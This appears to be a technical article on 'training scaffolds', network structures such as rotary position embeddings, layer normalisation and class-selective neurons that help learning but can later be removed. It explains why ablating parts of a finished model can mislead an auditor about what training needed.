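# Structures that neural networks need during training but not afterward, and what they mean for auditing a finished model

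## What it means to be needed for learning but not for running

A training scaffold is a part of a neural network, or a condition of its training, that helps the network learn a task and that engineers can remove afterwards with little loss in performance. Inspectors usually test whether a part of a finished network matters by removing it and measuring what breaks. Removing a scaffold at that stage breaks little, so an inspector may conclude that the part never mattered, even though it helped the network learn.

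### How a network gets its weights

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. According to Trott's *How a model got its weights*, a language model's weights usually start out random, and training updates them so that the model predicts text better.

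The updates need a measure of error. This is the loss, a single number that is high when the network's outputs on a batch of examples are wrong and low when they are right. Gradient descent, the standard training method, works out for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

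The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and training repeats with further examples, often for hundreds of thousands of steps. Each step follows the slope of the loss at the current weights, without accounting for better solutions further away. A temporary aid can therefore have a lasting effect on which solution training reaches.

Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The final checkpoint is the finished model. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights, so a run with a different seed is a new attempt at the same task.

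A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. A layer is a set of neurons that work in parallel on the output of the previous layer. Most language models are transformers, whose layers also contain attention heads. For each position in a text, an attention head computes how strongly to draw on each of the other positions and copies information from them in those proportions. One much-studied type, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies whatever came after it.

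### A solution can exist and still be out of reach

A network can represent a solution if its design allows some setting of the weights that performs the task. The solution is reachable if training by gradient descent, from a random start, finds such a setting in the time allowed.

*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) describes a computation that helped a network learn a task but wasn't needed once the network was trained. The small recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item and keeps a memory of fixed size, had to recall which value had followed which key in a sequence that was four-fifths noise. Runs on this task either stay at chance, about 3% correct, or jump to above 90%. With the standard design, 3 of 16 runs made the jump. Adding a computation that evens out the memory's contents each time the network reads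 them raised this to 9 of 16. Aquino-Michaels then used a constant learning rate and faded out the extra computation over the last 30% of training. Twelve of 16 runs ended as networks of the standard design with accuracies between 95% and just under 100%. The standard design could therefore represent the solution, but training rarely found it without the extra computation.

How often training succeeds without the extra computation depends on the rest of the recipe. With a constant learning rate, it succeeded 8 times in 16, which Aquino-Michaels could not distinguish statistically from 9. The extra computation made success more likely under one training schedule, but the task did not strictly require it.

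### Two tests for a scaffold

In a prevention test, the experimenter stops a part of the network from forming or working during some window of training, lets training finish, and compares the result with an ordinary run. In a removal test, the experimenter ablates the part in the finished network, typically by setting its output to zero, and measures the change without further training. A part is a scaffold if preventing it does clear damage but removing it does little.

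The word "ablation" can mislead here. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) notes that deep-learning researchers use it for a wide range of experiments, most of which change the network before training. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) explains that intervening on a trained model can show that a component is necessary at test time, but not whether it was necessary during learning.

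The two tests have four possible outcomes. The table uses invented numbers for a network that answers 90% of test questions correctly after ordinary training.

| Final score after preventing the part in training | Score after removing it from the finished network | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88% | Scaffold: needed for learning, not for running |
| 60% | 55% | Working part: needed for both |
| 89% | 55% | Replaceable part: the finished network relies on it, but training finds another way without it |
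| 90% | 89% | Dispensable, as far as these tests can show |

An auditor who has only the finished network can fill in only the middle column. In that column, the scaffold looks the same as the dispensable part, and the working part looks the same as the replaceable one. Preventing a part from forming can also raise the final score, say to 93%. In that case, the part was probably competing with something better.

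Neuroscientists make the same comparison with lesions. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) found that rats without motor cortex could not learn a precisely timed movement sequence, while rats that lost it after training performed the sequence as before. But in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) later found that the role of motor cortex in execution depends on how much flexibility the task demands.

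Real results are less clear-cut than the table, partly because "little cost" is a matter of judgement. When Aquino-Michaels abruptly switched off the extra computation in nine successful networks, seven still solved the task but lost 5 to 9 points of accuracy. Fading it out during training reduced accuracy very little, so much of that loss probably came from switching it off suddenly. Adding the computation after training rescued none of the twelve failed networks that were at chance, which is good evidence that it acts through learning.

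A structure may also affect how often training succeeds rather than how accurate the trained network is. In *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, Keskin (2026) trained simulated networks of spiking neurons with and without a small group of cells, 2% of the total, modelled on a fast-projecting type found in humans and great apes. The networks learned a simple two-way classification in 49 of 50 runs with these cells and in 35 of 50 without them. The runs that succeeded without the cells were about as accurate as the others, so comparing only successful networks would have missed the effect. Removing the cells after training changed nothing in 16 of 20 networks, but in one of the other four, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 62.0%. Evidently, the same cells can help only during training in most networks and still be needed afterward in a few. These figures need some caution,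 because every network in a separate batch of 13 seeds learned without the cells.

### Fading, left over, or needed

A transient structure appears during training and later fades. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked induction heads through the training of three language models in the one-billion-parameter class. In one of them, OLMoE, the two heads that were most selective when the circuit formed dropped from a selectivity score above 150 to 3 or less, and the early set of heads overlapped the final set by only about a third. The early heads may have helped the later ones form, may just have been the quickest to learn, or may even have held better heads back. The timeline is compatible with any of these explanations, so it cannot show that the early heads were needed.

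Ablating a part at an intermediate checkpoint gives more evidence than a timeline does, but it still doesn't settle whether learning required that part. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a period of training in which language models do worse than chance on a task with repeated names. Copying the repeated name was already hurting performance, while the mechanism that later suppresses the copying was still weak. Such an experiment establishes what a computation does at that point in training, but not how the finished network would have turned out if the computation had never formed.

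A vestigial structure is still present in the finished model but no longer does its earlier work. Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in The Gradient that criticises studying only finished models, takes the term from evolutionary biology, where the standard example is the human tailbone. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) reports a small case in a transformer with two layers of eight heads. The network saw two labelled images and then a third, and had to give the label of the one that matched the third. Early in training, the first-layer heads lowered the loss through their direct connection to the output. By the end, removing that connection lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The second layer still used the heads' output, so only the direct connection was vestigial. Nobody has shown that the network would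 have learned worse without this connection, so its early usefulness doesn't make it a scaffold.

Path dependence is a broader notion. The Alignment Forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. Some sensitivity is expected because the order of updates matters. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that applying update A and then update B can produce different weights from applying B and then A. If preventing a scaffold changes the finished model, that is path dependence, but the path can also affect the model when no part of it was necessary.

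In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small image classifiers that started from identical weights. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the reverse order, and both then received exactly the same further training on all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, with both networks at 97% or above. Yet the networks in these matched pairs disagreed on about 3% of test images, and their internal activations differed by 0.139 on a scale where zero means full agreement. In a longer experiment, the difference persisted after 50,000 shared updates. Neither order was needed for high accuracy, but the early training still had a lasting effect on the networks. It is less clear how much of that effect comes from task order itself, because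 Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that even extremely small disturbances in the first phase of training make otherwise identical runs diverge, and reversing the tasks is a large disturbance.

### How experimenters interfere with training

One method adds a penalty to the loss. Chen and colleagues used it on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, and on the attention heads in it that link grammatically related words. Their training objective was

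total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalizes such attention and suppresses the structure, a negative λ promotes it, and setting λ to zero ends the intervention. The experimenter can therefore suppress or promote the structure during any part of training. But this adds a second training objective, and gradient descent may lower the penalty by changing more than that structure.

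Singh and colleagues use a more direct method, which they call clamping. They hold chosen activations at set values throughout training while gradients go on updating the rest of the network. Clamping can withhold a part, by fixing its output at zero, or supply a perfect version of it from the first step. Their toy model shows what the second use reveals. Three lists of numbers, a, b and c, must together reproduce a target built from the correct lists a\*, b\* and c\*:

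loss = ½ × sum over i, j, k of (a\*ᵢ b\*ⱼ c\*ₖ − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²

The slope for each entry of a contains the product of entries of b and c. While all three lists are near zero, each receives almost no signal, and the loss stays on a plateau. Once they grow, they amplify one another, and the loss drops suddenly. Clamping c at its final value makes the drop come sooner. Clamping b as well removes the plateau, and a improves smoothly. So a part may be slow to form only because the other parts it works with have not formed yet. Singh and colleagues clamped parts of the real network in the same way and found three interacting pieces behind the sudden appearance of induction heads. Measurements on ordinary checkpoints had not separated these pieces, and such measurements are correlational because they change nothing in the training run.

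Clamping can also serve as a prevention test. Singh and colleagues held all but one of the second-layer heads at zero throughout training, and repeated this with each head as the one left active. Every network still reached near-perfect performance on its training data, but took longer to do so. The additional heads therefore sped up learning but were not needed to reach the solution. If training had stopped before the slower networks caught up, the same experiment would have made the extra heads look necessary. Aquino-Michaels met this problem in the memory task, where lowering the learning rate more slowly raised the standard network's successes from 3 to 11 of 16 at the same step count. Any claim that something is needed for learning therefore has to include the training budget and schedule.

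Singh and colleagues supply a part by clamping activations. Freezing weights copied from a finished network looks simpler, and they tried it with the first layer. The second layer learned much faster when the frozen weights came from a run with the same seed than when they came from a run with a different one, although both donor networks had solved the task. Different runs store the same information in different internal directions, so the result depended on the choice of donor as well as on the structure supplied.

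### When the intervention does the harm

If suppressing a part during training leaves a worse network, the part may have been needed, or the intervention may have harmed learning in general. Singh and colleagues saw the second problem when they forced first-layer heads to always attend to the previous item, which the induction circuit requires. Forcing one head made little difference, but forcing all eight slowed learning severely, probably because some of them had been helping another part of the circuit to form.

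In Keskin's network, one seed reached 99.5% accuracy when the special cells were absent from the start, but only 53.0% when Keskin removed them after five passes through the training data. Keskin's explanation is that the rest of the network had come to depend on them by then. The explanation rests on very few failures, but it suggests that removing a part midway through training can do damage that leaving it out from the start would not.

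One control is to suppress the structure during different periods of training. Equal damage in every period suggests that the suppression is generally harmful, while damage only in the period when the structure normally forms suggests that the model needed the structure then. The comparison has to allow for recovery time, so Chen and colleagues compared models both at a fixed training step and exactly 50,000 steps after the suppression ended.

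Another control applies the same intervention to a matched target, such as a different head of similar size and activity. *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) shows why this control is needed. Xu restricted the updates of a network's attention weights to three directions thought to be involved in forming its features. Grokking, the delayed jump from fitting the training examples to solving new ones, came about 2.3 times sooner. Three random directions worked equally well, so the speedup came from the restriction itself rather than the choice of directions.

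Experiments need several seeds because single runs diverge so readily, and they need more when the outcome is success or failure. Even with 16 seeds per condition, Aquino-Michaels could say only that the extra computation multiplied the chance of escaping the plateau at any given step by between 0.6 and 4.3, compared with a constant learning rate. This range includes 1, which would mean no effect.

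Finally, the experimenter can lift the suppression and continue training. If the structure then forms and performance returns to normal, the intervention did no permanent damage. Failure to recover is harder to interpret. In BERT, Chen and colleagues found that the grammatical attention heads came back after a short suppression but not after a long one. Yet the models that did worst on every measure were those whose suppression was lifted midway, while the network was suddenly shifting to an alternative strategy. Models whose suppression was lifted later did better, even though they never recovered the structure. The missing structure alone therefore cannot explain the worst results, and some of the damage must have come from the timing of the change in objective.

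## Components that engineers can remove after training

The attention heads that Chen and colleagues suppressed in BERT arose during training, so the researchers had to find them first. Components that engineers build into a network make cleaner test cases, because the engineers already know what each one computes and what removing it involves.

### Positional embeddings

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a list of numbers describing what that position is looking for, and a key, a list describing what it offers to other positions. Multiplying one position's query by another's key gives a score, and the head turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Nothing in this calculation depends on word order, so most language models add positional embeddings. The usual kind, rotary embeddings or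 RoPE, rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position in the text:

score(i, j) = (Rⁱqᵢ) · (Rʲkⱼ) / √d = qᵢ · (Rʲ⁻ⁱkⱼ) / √d

R is a fixed rotation and d is the length of the query. The two rotations partly cancel, so the score depends on the two tokens' content and the distance between them.

A transformer can also determine word order without positional embeddings. In a language model, each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions, and that restriction carries positional information. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the first attention layer can recover exact positions from it. Networks without positional embeddings can therefore represent position, and the open question was why they learn more slowly.

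The simplest example is a text that repeats a single token. Without positional embeddings, all the attention scores are equal, so position i puts a weight of 1/i on each of the i positions it can attend to. The head's output is a weighted average of identical vectors, so it is the same whatever the attention weights are. Changing the query and key parameters therefore has no effect on the loss, and gradient descent gets no signal about how to adjust them. The network's other operations treat each position separately, so the vectors stay identical across positions in every layer. With rotary embeddings, a head can favour some distances over others even in this text.

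Real text varies, but at the start of training a network hardly registers the variation, because the vectors that stand for different tokens begin as small random numbers. Gelberg and colleagues measure a head's positional preference as

A = (1/T) × sum over i and j ≤ i of cᵢⱼαᵢⱼ, where the cᵢⱼ for each i add up to zero

Here T is the length of the text, α is the attention weight, and c describes the pattern of interest. For instance, c can be positive for the current token and negative for earlier ones. Perfectly even attention gives A = 0. If the starting vectors differ from their running average by at most a small amount ε, then with high probability A and its slope with respect to the query and key weights are at most a constant times ε in every layer, however long the text is. Positional preferences can therefore develop only slowly at first. The theorem covers only the start of training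 and doesn't predict how long this slow development lasts. Measurements at initialisation agree with the theorem. The slopes were far smaller without rotary embeddings than with them, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

Gelberg and colleagues tested when positional embeddings matter by training a transformer with about 500 million weights for 16,000 steps and removing the embeddings at different times. They compared the results by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The model that never had positional embeddings finished at 23.77, and the model that kept them to the end finished at 21.72. Removing them at step 8,000 gave 22.42, and removing them at step 14,000 gave 21.73. The earlier removal gave a worse result even though it left four times as many steps for adapting, so more training with the embeddings evidently helped more than extra time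 to adjust to their absence.

This is close to the ideal pattern for a scaffold, with two reservations. First, the learning rate schedule changed along with the embeddings. In the last 2,000 steps, which Gelberg and colleagues call recalibration, the learning rate restarted at a peak of 0.001, compared with 0.0003 in the main training. Second, the experiment had a fixed training budget, so it doesn't show whether the model without embeddings would eventually have caught up.

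There is good evidence that training without a positional signal handicaps a model. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) reports perplexities of 17.2 to 17.5 for one-billion-parameter models with various kinds of positional signal and 21.0 for a model with none, although models without one became more competitive as they grew. A small positional signal seems to be enough. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) reports that rotating as little as 10% of the numbers in each query and key can match full rotation, while rotating far fewer, or none, slows training and can cause sudden spikes in the loss.

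Rotary embeddings limit how much text a model can handle, which gives engineers a practical reason to remove them. Some of the rotations are too slow to complete a full turn within the training length, so longer texts produce angles that did not occur in training. Gelberg and colleagues hid four labelled numbers in texts twice as long as those used in training and asked models for one of them. The ordinary rotary model never succeeded. The model that dropped its embeddings at step 14,000 succeeded 41.6% of the time, and the one trained without them from the start 36.2%. The embeddings thus helped the model learn but later limited the length of text it could handle. Removing them may not be enough, because *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* found that models without positional embeddings also failed beyond their training length. Gelberg and colleagues adjusted the sharpness of attention for longer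 texts, which may explain part of the disagreement.

They also removed the embeddings from models that other groups had already trained. SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens, regained over 95% of its benchmark performance after fewer than 5 billion further tokens. Sakana AI's announcement, *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, reports that recalibration takes less than 1% of the original training. That fits the 5 billion tokens, but the complete recalibration runs for this model used 30 to 120 billion, or 5% to 20%. After the longest run, the model slightly exceeded its original scores. The original model was not given the same extra training, so this improvement is weak evidence about the effect of removing the embeddings. The experiment within a fixed budget of 16,000 steps is better evidence.

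These SmolLM models also gained a component, a normalisation of queries and keys that stabilises training. At a learning rate of 0.001, recalibrating without it raised the final loss from 2.50 to 6.33. At 0.0003, leaving it out made almost no difference. Engineers could therefore remove rotary embeddings without adding a replacement, but only if they recalibrated at the lower learning rate.

The largest model to use the procedure so far has about 120 billion parameters. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes growing it in stages from smaller trained models and switching off the main rotary embeddings at the nine-billion-parameter stage. The loss rose by about 0.12, equivalent to a 13% rise in perplexity, and recovered quickly. Shravan switched them off before the final phase of that stage, when the learning rate falls very low, reasoning that a network can adapt only while its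 weights are still changing appreciably. The model mixes attention with recurrent layers, so the recovery suggests that removal also works beyond standard transformers. Shravan didn't train a version without rotary embeddings from the start or test the model on longer texts, so this case supports the claim that the embeddings can be removed but doesn't show whether they were needed during training.

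### An orthogonalised memory read

Aquino-Michaels's recurrent network, described earlier, also had a component that could come out, and there the experiments go further into why it helped. Its task is known as associative recall. The network stores the pairs of keys and values by adding them into a single matrix:

C = sum over stored items of w × k vᵀ

Here k and v are a key vector and its value vector, and w is a weight the network sets. To look something up, the network multiplies C by a query vector q. If q resembles one stored key, the result resembles that key's value, mixed with interference from everything else in the matrix.

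Because so much of the input is noise, most of what the network writes to the matrix C is useless. Within 200 training steps, the contents of C fell from about 11 effective independent directions to about 2.5. An extra computation, called orthogonalisation, evens out the strengths of these directions each time the network reads from C, so that a few strong ones don't dominate. It doesn't change the stored matrix.

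Successful runs perform at chance for hundreds or thousands of steps before they improve. The curve resembles grokking, except that the network has not first fit its training examples. During this plateau, orthogonalising the read made the gradients for the query and key weights more consistent across batches, with an agreement score of 0.42, compared with 0.20 without it.

Aquino-Michaels then tried to separate the possible causes. One variant used the orthogonalised read to compute the network's answers but not its gradients, and another did the reverse. Both failed in all eight runs. A third variant changed how the network writes to memory. It kept nearly 10 effective directions in C, but only 2 of 16 runs succeeded. Spreading the memory across many directions was therefore not enough, and the network had to learn through a read whose gradients matched what it computed.

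The failed networks had stored many of the associations but hadn't learned to produce the queries needed to retrieve them. These networks answered only about 3% to 14% of questions correctly, yet a simple decoder given the stored key recovered about 52% of the values from their memory. With the wrong key, it recovered about 5%. This helps explain why adding the orthogonalised read after training didn't fix networks stuck at chance, since it could improve the lookup but couldn't supply the missing queries.

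Once a network had learned good queries, it could largely do without the extra computation. But when this computation was faded out on a fixed timetable, one network failed because it was still escaping the plateau when the fading began. Aquino-Michaels therefore tied removal to accuracy, starting the fading 200 steps after accuracy first reached 80% and completing it over 500 steps. With this schedule, 13 of 16 runs succeeded, with a mean accuracy of 99.6%. That was one more success than with the fixed timetable and as many as when the component stayed in place. On a harder version of the task, 7 of 8 networks succeeded and finished without the component.

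The evidence that the component was *needed* is weaker, since changing the learning-rate schedule also rescued many runs of the standard network. The orthogonalised read also made each step about six times slower. In the time that networks with it took to succeed in 9 of 16 runs, the standard network with a constant learning rate succeeded in 14. The component still helped when both networks used the same schedule. Across three constant learning rates and three levels of difficulty, it multiplied the chance of escaping the plateau at any given moment by about 6.4 (plausible range 3.5 to 11.7). It seems to be one of several ways to help a network escape the plateau, and often not the fastest. These results come from a network with 78,000 weights and a single synthetic task, so it is unclear whether large language models have anything comparable.

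### Layer normalisation

Nearly all language models use layer normalisation, which keeps activations at a steady size as they pass through the network. For each token it subtracts the mean μ of the activations, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

LN(x) = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

Engineers introduced layer normalisation to stabilise training. It divides the activations by their standard deviation, which depends on all of them, so every component affects the influence of every other. This makes finished models harder to analyse.

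In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family of language models, which range from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced σ, the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by, with its average across tokens, which turns the operation into a fixed rescaling. Doing this everywhere at once damaged the models irreparably, so they replaced one normalisation at a time and trained briefly after each replacement, for 300 to 800 steps in all. They also added a penalty for variation in the size of activations between tokens. Some runs still failed when the gradients grew out of control.

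The table gives their losses on OpenWebText, the collection of web pages they used for the extra training.

| Model | Original | Extra training, normalisation kept | Extra training, normalisation removed | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

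The models without normalisation perform better than the originals, which had less training, but at every size they perform slightly worse than models that had the same extra training and kept their normalisation. Longer training didn't close this gap. Layer normalisation therefore seems to improve the finished model's performance a little, which makes it less purely a scaffold than rotary embeddings.

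Average loss does not fully describe the damage from removing normalisation. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, a handful of passages drove the average loss of the altered GPT-2 XL to 130, although its median loss was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original. The altered models were also overconfident. GPT-2 Medium has a few neurons in its last layer that use the normalisation to adjust how confident its predictions are. Neutralising any of the top three raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the altered one, where the neurons remained but no longer had a function without the normalisation.

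The final normalisation, just before the model's output, is the hardest to remove. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, explain why. With normalisation in place, doubling all the last activations leaves the output unchanged, so gradient descent has no reason to enlarge them. Without it, larger activations make the model more confident, and once the model favours the right token, more confidence means a lower loss. The activations then keep growing. Kanavalau and colleagues restrained them with a penalty:

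penalty = λ × (size of the last activations − target size)²

The penalty operates only during training, so it is itself a temporary aid that makes it easier to remove another one.

Kanavalau and colleagues phased out the normalisations all together rather than replacing them one by one. They mixed the normalised activations with a fixed rescaling and slowly shifted the balance toward the rescaling. On GPT-2 this gave losses similar to those of Baroni and colleagues. Kanavalau and colleagues also used the method while training small models, with up to 30 million parameters, from scratch. They began the phase-out once the learning rate had finished its initial rise, 5% of the way through training. With the final normalisation left in place, the loss ended 0.7% to 1.5% higher than in ordinary models. These models therefore did not need full normalisation for most of training.

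Neither set of experiments included a model without any normalisation from the start, so they don't show whether it was needed at the beginning. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Training a model of GPT-2's size with a substitute for layer normalisation from the start gave a loss 0.11 higher than training with layer normalisation and then removing it. The removal itself raised the loss by only 0.009. This is what one would expect of a structure that is needed during training but not afterward, but the removal result comes from a single run, and the model whose normalisation was removed had 5,000 extra steps of training. Normalisation also has other substitutes, as the orthogonalised read does. Kanavalau and colleagues note that engineers have trained deep networks without normalisation by choosing the starting weights carefully or scaling down each layer's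 contribution.

### When the rest of the network has to adapt

Most of the successful memory networks kept working when Aquino-Michaels simply switched the component off. The language models needed further training first. That difference matters for what a removal test can establish, and Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, examined it directly. They gave a small transformer a removable positional aid, a learned table B of bonuses for attending at particular distances:

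score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + g × B(j − i)

Setting g to zero removes the aid. The network also had a similar bonus for matching content, which made almost no difference. The task was again associative recall, and the aid was off during the final test for every network in the table below.

| How the network trained | Accuracy without the aid |
|---|---|
| Aid faded out between steps 600 and 1,050, then absent until step 3,600 | 73% |
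| Aid never present | 9% |
| Aid present throughout | 10% |
| Aid switched off abruptly at step 600 | 10% |
| Aid switched off abruptly at step 1,050 | 29% |
| Aid present throughout, then 2,550 further steps without it | 18% |

The network that had the aid throughout scored 77% with it switched on. By the two tests described earlier, the aid is a working part, because preventing it ruins learning and removing it from the finished network ruins performance. Yet the same design can reach 73% without the aid if it is withdrawn gradually during training. A removal test on the finished network cannot reveal this, because it only shows whether these particular weights rely on the aid.

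The speed at which the aid was removed mattered more than the exact shape of the fade. Several smooth fades gave about 75%, while removing the aid in two steps gave 21%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small change in g leaves the network close enough to a good solution for training to follow it, while a large change leaves it too far away. They also report that the attention heads responsible for recall became important only after the aid was gone. But they measured only every 300 steps, and the heads first passed the threshold for importance between steps 900 and 1,200, so this change may have begun while the aid was still fading.

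On another task, inferring a linear rule from examples, a network trained without the aid reached a loss of 0.072, close to the 0.065 achieved with fading. Training barely needed the aid, but the ordinary network still relied on it once finished. Its loss rose from 0.066 to 0.130 when the aid was switched off.

Networks can sometimes recover from abrupt removal. Gelberg and colleagues switched off rotary position embeddings in a single step, and their language model recovered within 2,000 steps. A plausible reason is that much of what a language model has learned doesn't depend on exact positions, so it still has a useful starting point, whereas Yang and colleagues' network had one task and relied on the aid for nearly all of it. Most of Yang and colleagues' experiments used networks with only about 35,000 weights, so larger networks may not fail in the same way.

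"Removable" can mean that a finished network still works when someone switches the component off, or that further training can produce a similar network that works without it. GPT-2's layer normalisation is removable only in the second sense, and the further training changed the network's activations as well as its loss. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the activations for the first token of a text grew to several times the size of those for other tokens, but in the version without normalisation they stayed at an ordinary size. Findings about the inner workings of the altered model may therefore not hold for the original.

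The network may also have relearned the task without the component during further training. To rule this out, experimenters need to compare it with a network trained without the component from the start, for at least as long as the further training lasted. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a network trained for 3,600 steps without the aid scored 9%, while one trained for 2,550 steps without it after a gradual fade scored 73%. In Gelberg and colleagues' experiment, a model trained for 16,000 steps without rotary embeddings remained well behind one that trained without them for only its last 2,000 steps. In both cases, the network that started with the component must have kept something it learned while the component was present.

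## Class-selective neurons and syntactic attention heads

Researchers can't switch off a structure that forms by itself the way engineers can switch off a component they built, so they usually test whether learning depended on it by penalising it during training. Chen and colleagues did this with BERT's grammatical attention heads. Another group did the same with neurons in image classifiers that respond mainly to one category of image, and that experiment comes closer to showing a structure that the network needs while it learns but not afterward.

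### Neurons that favour one class

An image classifier learns to sort photographs into classes, such as the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. Some of its neurons respond far more to one class than to the others. Researchers measure this with a selectivity index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average activation for all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 for tabby cats and 0.3 for everything else scores (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. A neuron with a low score can still be informative. For example, one that responds equally to half the classes, and not at all to the rest, scores only about 0.33.

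Class-selective neurons look like an obvious way for a network to recognise things, but early ablation experiments gave conflicting answers about whether they mattered. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that ablating single neurons could not settle the question, both because removal tests don't show what learning required and because several neurons may do the same job, so that losing one costs little. They therefore added the index to the training objective:

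loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity index)

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In a small network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a penalty that cut the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy did not fall back to its ordinary level until the penalty reduced the index to about 0.12. In another network, trained on ten classes, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

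Under such a penalty, a network could still keep the same selectivity, spread across combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these had also become less selective. Their results made class selectivity look dispensable, or even harmful. But they kept the penalty constant throughout training in nearly all their experiments, so they could not tell whether selectivity mattered more at some times than at others.

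### A rise in the first epoch

Three years later, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked the index as ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, was trained on ImageNet. The network has four successive modules of several layers each. A "neuron" here is a channel, a detector that the network applies at every position in the image.

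Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). The rise was already visible after 2,000 batches of 128 images, about a fifth of the way through that epoch. In the first three modules, the selectivity index then fell quickly over the next few epochs and settled at roughly 0.2 to 0.4. In the last module it stayed high, at around 0.7, which is unsurprising because that module feeds the layer that predicts the class.

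Ranadive and colleagues then silenced channels at different epochs, one module at a time, starting with the most selective channels, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. They rescaled each curve to compare the weak early network with the stronger later one. In the first and third modules, silencing selective channels did more damage early in training than late. The second module showed this pattern less clearly.

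However, silencing random channels in these three modules did more damage than silencing selective ones at every epoch. The selective neurons were therefore never the most important ones in those modules, even when they mattered most. Silencing selective channels did more damage than silencing random ones only in the last module, where this held throughout training. Like other ablations at intermediate checkpoints, these don't show whether learning depended on the selective neurons.

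### When the penalty does damage

To test that, Ranadive and colleagues applied the selectivity penalty to the first three modules, starting and stopping it at different epochs. The table gives the results for the strongest penalty, α = −20.

| When the penalty was on | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| From the start onward | Clearly lower, and still lower after 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | About the same |
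| From the start, then off after four epochs | Lower at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |

The penalty stays on in both of the first two rows, so both networks have to finish with very little selectivity in their first three modules. The difference is whether the network had a selective phase at the beginning. A network that had one could later do without selectivity, while one that never did remained worse, as one would expect of a scaffold.

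It also partly addresses the worry that a strong penalty simply harms learning. The penalty was strong, since with α = −20 an average index of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, and a classifier that guesses among 1,000 classes has a loss of about 6.9. Yet the same penalty did almost no damage when it began at epoch 1. An untrained network may still be more easily disturbed than one with an epoch of training, whatever the penalty targets. Applying an equally strong penalty to some unrelated property of the neurons from the start would test this.

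Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also lowered accuracy, even at modest strengths, and both rewards and penalties led the network to predict a few classes too often early on. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the network naturally learns about the right amount of selectivity, but the results would look much the same if any strong interference with the neurons at that stage disrupted training.

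The strength of the penalty matters too. Applying it from the start of training made little difference at α = −1, did some harm at −5, and did a lot of harm only at −10 and −20. The results with weaker penalties agree with Leavitt and Morcos, who found that mild penalties from the start did no harm or even helped. The experiments suggest that a network needs some early selectivity to learn well, but evidently less than it develops in ordinary training.

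The third row of the table also limits the claim, because the network caught up after the penalty ended. This suggests that the first epoch is not a unique opportunity. Selectivity may have risen late, once the penalty was gone, or the network may have found another way to learn. In either case, missing the usual selective phase only delayed learning. The loss of accuracy lasted only when the penalty never ended.

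Ranadive and colleagues repeated the main comparison on two smaller networks from the same family, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. An early penalty hurt these as well, although their selectivity rose noticeably only in the last two modules.

### A possible linear shortcut
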